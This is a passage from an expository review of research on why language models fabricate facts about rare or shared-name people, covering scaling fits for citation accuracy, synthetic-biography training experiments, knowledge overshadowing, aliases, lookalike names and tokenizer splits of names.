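Most developers keep their training text private, which rules out counts of this kind. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, got around this by asking about something with a public catalogue. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and got back 8,913 references. A verification service looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records. A matching field earned points and a contradicted field lost them. The researchers multiplied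 the result by a score for relevance to get a quality between 0 and 1, and fitted this formula:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in the model and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit used 16 dense models, which are models that use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. It gave $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$. These constants make sense only if $P$ is in billions. The formula then predicts the following scores:

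| Model size | 32 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Since $\alpha$ is about 3.2 times $\beta$, making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600.

The reasoning behind the formula treats recall as picking a signal out of noise. A model stores far more facts than its hidden states have independent directions, so facts have to share directions, an arrangement called superposition. When the model reads out one fact, the facts that overlap with it add interference. If the directions are more or less random in a space of $N$ dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Smith and colleagues suppose that a fact's signal grows as a power of its frequency, $f^b$, and that the model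 recalls the fact when

$$f^b > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A larger model has a lower noise level, and more text gives a stronger signal. Quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the noise.

To get from one fact to a whole topic, they rank the topic's facts by frequency. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item at rank $k$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$. They assume that facts do too, and that all the frequencies on a topic rise together as $S^{\delta}$. Putting this into the condition above and solving for the last rank that still clears the noise gives

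$$k^* \propto N^{1/(2ab)} \, S^{\delta/a}.$$

The logarithm of $k^*$ is then a weighted sum of $\log N$ and $\log S$. If $N$ grows as a power of $P$, this becomes the sum inside the formula, which $\sigma$ turns into a score. Smith and colleagues call this a motivation, not a derivation. The data determine only the combined weights, so nobody can check the separate exponents, and a different theory could lead to the same curve. The account also treats overlap as random, but facts about two people with the same name presumably overlap more than they would by chance, and the formula has no term for this.

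The formula explains 60 per cent of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and the topic adds 18 percentage points. Smith and colleagues report 74 to 94 per cent within single families of models, but each of those fits uses only three to six models. In the wider set, all 38 models except Grok 3 did better on topics with more literature.

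$S$ counts published works on a topic, not how often training text mentions any one of them. A low $S$ also makes the task harder because there are fewer right answers. The catalogue has 32 works on rural dropout prevention, so a model that has to list ten must name almost a third of them, whereas any of 1.2 million works will do for climate change. The prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, so a model that could recall only three had no good way to stop there. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Some of that gap is probably due to the shortage of right answers rather than weaker recall.

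Citation counts are better evidence about individual works. The median paper among Llama 3.1's correctly recalled references had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model recalled papers that were more obscure, as the signal-to-noise account predicts.

With nothing to recall, the smallest models instead filled in common names as authors. One produced nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years. Another used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and used "Smith" in all 24 topics. A reader who checks such a reference may well find a real Smith who works in the field.

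Smith co-founded the verification service, so the other four researchers tested it without him. In their tests, it never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

Extrapolations from such curves are too unreliable to use as forecasts. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention, although their printed constants give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues earlier estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare questions, which is about 20,000 times the 50 trillion estimate. The tasks differ, but not by enough to explain that gap.

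### Where frequency explains little

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between a medical concept's frequency and how often models invent a code for it. They gave three recent models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Between 14 and 19 per cent of the codes the models returned don't exist. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its rate of invented codes was −0.04, which means the rate was slightly higher for rarer concepts, but frequency accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation.

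This looks like a contradiction of everything above, but the frequencies come from 100,000 discharge summaries and not from training text. A condition that doctors write about every day need not have its code printed anywhere very often. By the logic of Kandpal and colleagues, the count to use would be the number of documents that contain both the condition and its code. The study does show that familiarity with a subject is no protection when the question asks for an arbitrary number attached to it. (Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system.)

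Models also make errors on facts they demonstrably have, which is a more serious challenge to predicting recall from counts. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested a Llama 2 model on the same fact in several wordings. The model completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise with "mathematics", but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was not clear. In 200 such failures, the kind of error had no significant relation to the subject's page views. Less-viewed subjects had more errors, but this relation was weak.

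Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this on a large scale, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer comes. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking about it in four ways, two of them in reverse, such as asking which band played its first gig at a certain club. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they didn't write out intermediate steps first.

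The leading models stored facts about rarely visited subjects only a few percentage points less often than facts about popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. This suggests that the curve Kandpal and colleagues drew reflects both whether a model has stored a fact and how easily the model can recall it.

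Part of the gap may arise because the recall test is stricter than the storage test. A model passes the storage test if it can either complete the passage or answer a direct question that replaces the passage's last sentence, but it passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. Some gap would therefore appear even if all stored facts were equally accessible. The facts tested are also fairly easy for the models. Every subject has a Wikipedia page, which excludes anyone as obscure as the peat surveyor, and a filter removed any fact whose questions had several answers or needed clarification, which excludes most shared names.

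A model can also fail to recall a fact that it has stored and still be certain of its wrong answer. *HACK* (2025) reports high certainty in 9 to 43 per cent of these failures, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also describes confident errors of this kind.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether common words simply crowd out the right answer. The experiment removed the component associated with frequent tokens from the hidden state. This pushed models towards rarer words, but it recovered the right answer in only 1.7 to 5.4 per cent of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 per cent for a random change of the same size. Weakening the common answer helps little if the right one has too little support of its own.

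### Choosing between two people

How often a fact appears in training text may predict whether a model has stored it. But *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that this frequency doesn't explain why a model with the right facts picks the wrong entity. That choice depends on how strongly each candidate is associated with the words in the question.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names, a description that fits both people, and one decisive fact that rules out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, six of the eight set-ups made no errors. The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately, and between 36 and 80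 per cent of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both of these correctly.

All eight set-ups made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, the opposite of what one would expect. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the error rate was 8.2 per cent in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the others. A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues measured fame by page views, page length and links, and had no access to training text. They suspect that the errors come from strong ties between a person and a particular award, post or field, which a general measure of fame would miss.

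How often training text mentions an entity can directly affect a model's choices, at least early in training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models on questions such as which of two countries is larger. At first the models picked whichever country the text had mentioned more often. Later they picked by position in the question, and finally, given enough examples of the task, by actual size. When the researchers selected text that mentions all countries about equally often, the early preference weakened. This is evidence that frequency caused the preference, but text chosen to mention Luxembourg as often as China also differs in subject matter, which may also have contributed to the change.

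The same early phase appears in OLMo-2 with 32 billion parameters, where frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of 18 tests at the first saved checkpoint. By the end of training, other strategies had largely replaced reliance on frequency, which may be why Hu and colleagues saw no preference for more famous entities in finished models. Some of the effect remained in the small models, which were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent country. However, both studies gave the model two different names. A question about Ruth Palmer contains only one, so the model has to detect that it could refer to more than one person.

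## Experiments that train models on invented people

Training text mentions famous people more often, but it also describes them in more varied wording and connects them to more other facts. Counts from real training text therefore can't fully isolate the effect of frequency. Researchers can isolate it by training models on text about invented people.

Many later studies have adapted a design from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). A program makes up a person by drawing a full name, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random from lists. It then fills in templates to make sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and varies their wording and order to produce many biographies of the same person. The researchers train a new model on the biographies and test which facts it can produce. They count each time the model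 reads a person's facts as one exposure.

If one invented person has 1,000 exposures and another has 100, nothing else about them differs systematically. The model can't have read about either of them before, and it can't guess their details from their names. An Icelandic surname hints at where a real person was born, but invented people's surnames are unrelated to their birthplaces. Kandpal and colleagues also changed the counts directly, by deleting documents and retraining a model, but their deletions shortened the training as well.

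### Exposures and storage space

Recording a choice among $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a birth city from a list of 200 takes 7.6 bits. A whole person in this design takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li use the probabilities a model gives to the right names and values to calculate how many bits it has stored, then divide by its number of parameters. Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. One person takes up about 24 parameters after 1,000 exposures and 48 after 100. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

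At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. It therefore seems unlikely that a model can't answer questions about a peat surveyor because it lacks space. But the models in these experiments were trained only on biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each person had 100 exposures, models stored only about a twentieth as much about the people. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special token in front of all the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, without any explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a website's domain name to work the same way.

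Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models with 70 million parameters on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Recall depended on whether the share of biographies passed a threshold. The models recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 per cent of the text or less, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, recall stayed near zero even after training 16 times as long, when each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Above the threshold, models began recalling facts after a few hundred exposures.

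So the total number of exposures doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns about someone. Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a packing problem, in which a model has limited capacity and training tends to use it where it improves predictions most. Storing a birth city helps only when that person comes up, so its value depends on the share of the text that is about that person. If the same capacity would improve predictions more on web text, the best policy is to store nothing about the person, however long training lasts. The effect is much stronger than in the junk experiment, presumably because web text gives a small model much else worth learning.

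Larger models have lower thresholds because extra capacity brings them diminishing gains on web text. The percentages therefore don't apply to commercial models, but the reasoning does apply to a person mentioned 40 times in trillions of words. The same reasoning suggests training on a random subset of the people, so that each gets a larger share of the text. When Gu and colleagues tried this, the model memorised more people in total.

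A model can store a fact, though, and still fail to recall it when asked. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of 10,000 invented people in two ways. Some models were trained on all the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people. Others were trained on the biographies and questions mixed together. Both groups stored the biographies, but accuracy on questions about the other half was more than 38 percentage points higher with mixed training. This reproduces, under controlled conditions, the gap between stored and recalled facts that Calderon and colleagues measured.

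### When fabrication begins

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested small models throughout training and found three phases. A model first learned which values were possible, for instance that a sentence about someone's studies ends in one of 100 subjects. Its scores then stopped improving for a period almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, it began to connect particular people with particular facts.

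During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed for recall. Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens, and here it has to bring information from the person's name to the point where the model gives the answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

They also tested the model on 16,000 people who appeared in none of its training text. The best prediction for an unseen person is a probability of 1 per cent for each of the 100 subjects, and the model predicted roughly this during the plateau. Once it started learning facts about the people in its training text, it also started predicting specific facts about the unseen people with too much confidence.

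The change shows in the training penalty, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Spreading probability evenly over 100 subjects gives a penalty of 4.6 whichever subject is right. If a model puts 90 per cent on one wrong subject and divides the rest evenly, the penalty is 6.9, so an average above 4.6 on strangers means the model is making confident errors. Nobody had graded this model or rewarded it for guessing, so the incentives that OpenAI criticises aren't needed to start fabrication, though they may encourage it.

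In one run, Zucchet and colleagues came close to testing the effect of rarity directly. They trained a model on 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the others. Given the length of the training, that works out to about 89 exposures for each celebrity and 11 for everyone else. The model answered correctly about the celebrities but was right only about half the time about the others. It had enough capacity to store everyone, since it had 44 million parameters and the information about all these people amounts to about 7.5 million bits.

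Mentioning some people more often than others in the training text can also help a model learn about the rest. This shortens the plateau, because the model can develop its attention patterns on the frequently mentioned people and then use them for everyone. However, it then learns facts about the least mentioned people more slowly.

### Testing the bound on facts seen once

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tests the calibration bound with real films instead of invented people. The researchers took 20,000 records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They repeated some records more than others and drew 5,000 at random as training text. They fitted a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. When they changed the frequencies so that more facts appeared only once, the model fabricated more records.

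Next, they counted some training records an extra time in the model, without changing the share of facts seen once in the data. This made the model less calibrated, and it fabricated less. Both results are consistent with the bound. The link between facts seen once and fabrication also appeared when large language models were given such records in their input.

A bigram model has a source of error that the theory's ideal learner doesn't. After "Denis Villeneuve", it can produce the genre of any of his films, because its prediction no longer depends on the title. This would happen even if its training text covered every film. Such errors resemble blending two people with the same name, since the model switches from one record to another at an item they share.

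The error rate in the experiment, like the one in the bound, is an average over everything a model writes, so it can fall just because the model writes more about well-covered films.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can be given a rare fact and still answer with a more common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how it grows.

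These experiments train models on two groups of statements that share some of their words. The statements in the common group all have one answer, and those in the rare group have another. In one task, five questions about where different events took place all have the answer "Dubai". A sixth, about a company moving its headquarters to London, has the answer "Istanbul". The locations are arbitrary so that the model can't use what it already knows. If the model answers "Dubai" to the sixth question, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one.

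The error measure $R$ is the rate at which a model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer where it is right. If the model gets 90 per cent of the common questions right and gives the common answer to 45 per cent of the rare ones, $R$ is 0.5. The researchers varied the ratio $P$ of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1, and found that

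$$R = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants that they fit to the data. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The line must flatten eventually, because a model can't give the wrong answer more than 100 per cent of the time. The mentions of the two Ruth Palmers have a ratio of about 1,250:1, far beyond the tested range.

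In the tasks with ordinary sentences, each set contains exactly one rare statement, while the number of competing statements rises from 2 to 100. Any increase in errors at higher ratios must therefore come from the competition. This is good evidence that a famous namesake could cause errors beyond those due to rarity, although the shared words in these tasks are not people's names. Zhang and colleagues stress that a common fact can also overshadow one that isn't rare.

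Errors also increased when the shared words outnumbered the distinguishing ones by a wider margin. If this carries over to names, asking about "Ruth Palmer, who surveyed peat bogs in Ireland in the 1950s" should lead to fewer errors than asking about "Ruth Palmer, the surveyor". Larger models had more overshadowing, even though they generally recall more rare facts. Both findings can hold if size helps a model store facts but also strengthens the common pattern that competes with them.

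A model can sometimes produce the rare answer once something weakens the common one. Zhang and colleagues compare the probability of each candidate answer $y$ for the full question $X$ with its probability for a version $X'$ that leaves out the distinguishing words. They then rank the candidates by

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X').$$

"Leeds" would gain little because it would be likely with or without the words "peat surveyor". "Athlone" would gain more if the model had linked it to those words. Combining this method with a related adjustment for candidates that become likely only with the full question raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 21.6 to 49.5 per cent on the study's test with random words. The model had evidently learned many of the rare answers that it wasn't giving.

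Descriptive names can cause similar errors in deployed models. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Jared Kaplan, who wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws. This is a single example, but *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of confusion even among highly cited papers with similar titles, with models combining details from several real papers into references that don't exist.

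### Names built from pieces of real names

Two names can also interfere with each other when they only look alike. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by fine-tuning models, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. They first confirmed that a Qwen model gets worse at recalling old facts as it learns new ones. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably known fell by about 15 percentage points, but stayed stable when the training examples contained only known facts.

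They then taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After a million facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on the old facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale.

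A version with 10,000 new facts used two intermediate kinds of name, made by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of a random identifier. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how similar the hidden states for the new names were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

| Kind of new name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
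|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the model simply ran out of space, or picked up a habit of answering everything, random identifiers should do about as much damage as realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues instead describe the model's memory as a single table of numbers that holds all the facts at once. The model looks up a place with a key, $k$, which is the list of numbers that represents the place. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then changes the score of each possible country $y$ for Milan by

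$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

$u_y$ represents the country $y$, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the model's predicted answers, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The angle brackets denote a measure of how much two lists of numbers overlap. The model becomes more likely to place Milan in Greece if the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap a lot, but its predictions about Milan don't change if the keys don't overlap at all.

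The theory predicts the order of the four rows in the table, but not the amounts. In the theory, damage grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old ones. Given the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers should do more damage than 10,000 realistic names, but they did less. This is probably because hidden states have a lot in common whatever the input, so a similarity of 0.45 overstates how much an identifier overlaps with a city. Kaplan and colleagues also present the theory as qualitative.

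Realistic names look like the names of cities, and the model also represents them as cities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of spelling from the effect of category. The new names also damaged facts that the model had learned well, which is the reverse of the peat surveyor's problem. The theory suggests that facts about her would be more vulnerable, because a fact is easier to lose when the right answer has only a small lead over the next one. Facts that appear rarely in training probably have small leads, but the experiment tested only facts that the model had answered consistently.

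### No two people with the same full name

In nearly all these designs, every person has a unique full name. Zucchet and colleagues draw first and middle names from a list of 900 common ones and last names from a list of 1,000, and allow no duplicate full names. The biographies in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also have unique names. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) gives pairs of invented housemates the same address but identifies each person by full name. Unique names remove ambiguity about who a question refers to, and a study of shared names would need to keep that ambiguity.

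In Allen-Zhu and Li's runs with ten million people, each combination of first and last name belonged to about 25 people, whose names differed only in the middle name. Large enough models still recalled almost everything after 1,000 exposures. Sharing most of a name therefore needn't prevent recall if the question includes the part that differs and the model has been trained many times on facts about each person.

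Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, come closest to testing a fully shared name. They gave each of 1,000 invented people two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. In a GPT-2 model, the predictions grew more certain through most of the layers but less certain in the last few, where the two answers competed. However, the study treats the biographies as conflicting accounts of one person, and they are otherwise identical, so a question can't specify which university is meant by including another fact, such as the birthplace.

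As of December 2026, a search of the literature turns up no experiment that gives several invented people the same full name. Existing designs could easily be adapted to do this. Researchers could give one Ruth Palmer 100 exposures in every run and vary her namesake's exposures from none to 100,000, keeping the total amount of text constant. They could then ask the model about the first woman, with and without a description that fits only her. If rarity were the only problem, her namesake's exposures would not affect answers to the questions with a description. If sharing a name also causes errors, the model would answer those questions less accurately as the namesake's exposures increased.

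## Tests with shared names, aliases and names that look like ordinary words

Tests of finished models have much the same gap as the training experiments. A test question needs one right answer, and the easiest way to ensure this is to leave out every name that could mean two people. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), for example, includes a test on the birthdays of public figures that uses only names that are unambiguous on Wikipedia. GPT-4 got 99 per cent right for the people whose names are most common in a large web corpus, and 23 per cent for those whose names are least common. For Jacques Hanegraaf, it gave a date in November 1960 when the right one was in December.

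This filter makes the test good evidence about rarity, because the number of times the name appears is close to the number of times the person is mentioned, and a wrong birthday is unlikely to belong to a famous namesake. But it also means the result applies to fairly distinctive names. The same is true of RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues' dataset of aliases, which leaves out namesakes and any alternative name that is another entity's main name.

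Datasets about ambiguity can filter out the opposite kind of name. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests whether models ask clarifying questions, and leaves out names with one overwhelmingly dominant meaning because asking about those would be unnatural. "Ruth Palmer", with 99.9 per cent of its mentions about the swimmer, would be too ambiguous for RedirectQA but not ambiguous enough for a test of clarifying questions.

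### One name for a company and something else

In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, in four studies. They used 49 names with two well-known meanings, such as Jaguar, Apple, Nike and Boeing. Each name refers to a company and also to an animal, a fruit, a mythical figure, a person, a place or an abstract idea.

The researchers first asked each model about both meanings of a name, such as "fruit Apple" and "company Apple", and kept only names for which every model could describe both. To see which meaning each model tended to choose, they then asked the models to group lists of names by what the names had in common, without suggesting how. All six models tended to choose the animal or fruit over the company, but the company over the person or place.

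The third study tested whether the models could apply stored knowledge. The researchers asked for a property that fits only one meaning of the name, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked whether the reply was about the right entity. Some questions also gave the entity's type, as in "the company Apple". The table gives averages over the six models.

| Question | Right meaning, when the model prefers it | Right meaning, when the model prefers the other |
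|---|---|---|
| Gives only the property | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Also names the type | 99.0% | 85.1% |

Naming the type removed nearly all errors on preferred meanings, but only about two-fifths of the errors on less preferred ones. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", it replied that Boeing is a corporation. Missing knowledge can't easily explain these errors, because all the models had already described both meanings. Models can avoid this bias, though. Llama 3 always chose the less preferred meaning when the question named its type, and GPT-4o did so 90 per cent of the time.

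The test has only 49 names, so each is worth about two percentage points and small differences between models mean little. The researchers also graded only whether a model chose the right meaning, so a reply that gave the wrong birthday for the right Mr Boeing would count as a success.

The fourth study turned the models' answers into yes-or-no questions and asked the same models those questions. No model confirmed all of its earlier answers. GPT-3.5 answered that Walt Disney was not born on 5 December 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one.

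Models usually preferred the meaning with more Wikipedia page views. When asked for a birth date, they tended to treat Disney, Tesla and Versace as people, and each person's page has more views than the company's. No model treated Boeing as a person unless the question said "person", although the company's page has only about 1.5 times as many views as its founder's. If models weighted the two meanings by page views, the founder would have had 40 per cent of the weight even before the question mentioned a birth date. Page views are probably misleading here because the relevant measure is how often "Boeing" alone refers to the man, and writers usually call him William Boeing and the company just Boeing.

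### Models rarely ask which one

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, but only some because of a shared name. For example, "Who is Ben Stone?" could refer to several fictional characters. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked the question itself, they typically gave an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so for at most about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions.

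Su and Cardie's conclusion that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it is partly right. However, the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that gave every question that label would score 100% on the ambiguous ones.

Newer models may differ more from one another. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), where the models could search, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 66 of 105 requests about the Irish market until the ambiguity was cleared up. Three other models answered, but sometimes about Ohio instead of Ireland.

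### One person under several names

RedirectQA tests the reverse problem by keeping the entity the same and changing its name. Nishida and colleagues took 14,672 facts from Wikidata and wrote a question about each, using the title of the entity's Wikipedia page as its name. They then made 15,888 more versions with alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who types "NYT" to the page for *The New York Times*. Thirteen models answered the questions from memory.

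In one example, Pythia-12B, an open model with public training text, was asked which sport José García Castro plays and wrongly answered "baseball". When only the name in the question was changed, to his nickname Pepillo II, the model correctly answered "soccer". A test that used only the title of his Wikipedia article would therefore have recorded this fact as unknown. One possible reason for the difference is that José, García and Castro are all very common names that the model had seen in text about many other people, whereas hardly anyone else is called Pepillo II. The model may also just have guessed, since soccer is a likely sport for someone with a Spanish nickname.

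More often, using an alternative name makes answers less accurate. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also answered "actor" for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when his surname was misspelled as "Covaleski". "Actor" seems to be the model's default answer for unfamiliar names.

In a pilot with 14,489 question pairs, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7 per cent of pairs. This figure understates how much the name matters, because two wrong answers count as no change. The published counts imply that Pythia-12B lost about 40 per cent of its right answers when an alternative name replaced the usual one, and corrected about 8 per cent of its wrong ones.

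In the main test, the size of the effect depended on the kind of alternative name:

| Kind of alternative name | Example | How often the outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "J M Coetzee" without full stops | Least often |
| Common error | "Christian Ronaldo" | In between |
| Alias or abbreviation | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | Most often |

Initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Longer versions of a name caused fewer problems, perhaps because they often contain words from the usual name. In several model families, larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

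Nishida and colleagues also separated the effect of an entity's frequency from the effect of its name's frequency. They counted all mentions of the entity in the training text, and also counted just the mentions that used the name in the question. Because the two counts tend to rise together, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely one count tracks accuracy when the other is held fixed.

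For usual names, the entity's total count remained correlated with accuracy (0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model), while the name's count had almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.01). For alternative names, both counts usually mattered, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.15 for the entity and 0.03 to 0.11 for the name. Text that uses one name therefore seems to help with questions that use another, though even the highest correlation, 0.20, accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The analysis covers only about a seventh of the question versions, because the researchers dropped any with a count of zero.

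This seems to happen even without the model explicitly recognising that two names belong together. When asked directly whether two names referred to the same entity, Pythia-12B had a balanced accuracy of 52 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

These results complicate the idea of a generic name, because a rare alias can lead to a wrong answer about a famous musician even though nobody else has that alias. For the peat surveyor, the best name to use might be the one used in reports about her, such as "R. M. Palmer", even if her full name seems clearer to the user.

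### Names that look like something else

Before a model can say anything useful about a person, it has to recognise that the name is a person's. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* with more than 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, syndrome or bacterium. They put each name into five short texts and asked models to pick out personal information. In one example, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site and adds that the culprit had probably been there for days. Adomite is a real surname, one letter away from the mineral adamite, and popular models classified Adomite as a substance.

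GPT-5 recognised 97 per cent of common American first names in such texts but only 72 per cent of the lookalikes, and 12 per cent of those that resembled minerals. GPT-5-mini did better, with 86 per cent of all lookalikes and 58 per cent of the mineral-like ones. People also found the texts difficult. Volunteers correctly labelled 66 per cent of a sample of names that models often got wrong, and labelled 40 per cent of real places, minerals and other non-human names as people.

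Rarity explains only part of this. Among names that resembled organisations or bacteria, those with more Google results were generally easier to recognise. Most models recognised mineral-like names slightly better as the names became more common, but did worse on the most common ones.

Hints helped if they were specific enough. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider carefully whether an unusual phrase could be a name left its score on mineral-like names at 33 per cent. Adding a worked example, in which "Italys" is a woman's name, raised it to 83 per cent. Users are unlikely to know to include such an example, but newer models may need it less, since Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash recognised 92 to 93 per cent of all lookalikes without it.

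The test doesn't measure factual recall, because it doesn't require information about who Adomite is. But it suggests that a model could answer a question about a rare person by describing a mineral. Names that are also ordinary words carry a similar risk. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), the older model BERT-large interpreted "Chronic" in its medical sense in a post about concert tickets, although the word was the title of a Dr. Dre album. GPT-4o occasionally made similar mistakes.

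### How tokenizers split names

Before a model receives text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens from a fixed list, so "Emily" may be one token while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 names, or under 5 per cent, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

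Common and short names were more likely to be single tokens, but differences between demographic groups remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency and length. The odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for names associated with men as for those associated with women. Compared with names associated with non-Hispanic white voters, the odds were less than half as high for names associated with Black or Hispanic voters and about 1.5 times as high for those associated with Asian and Pacific Islander voters.

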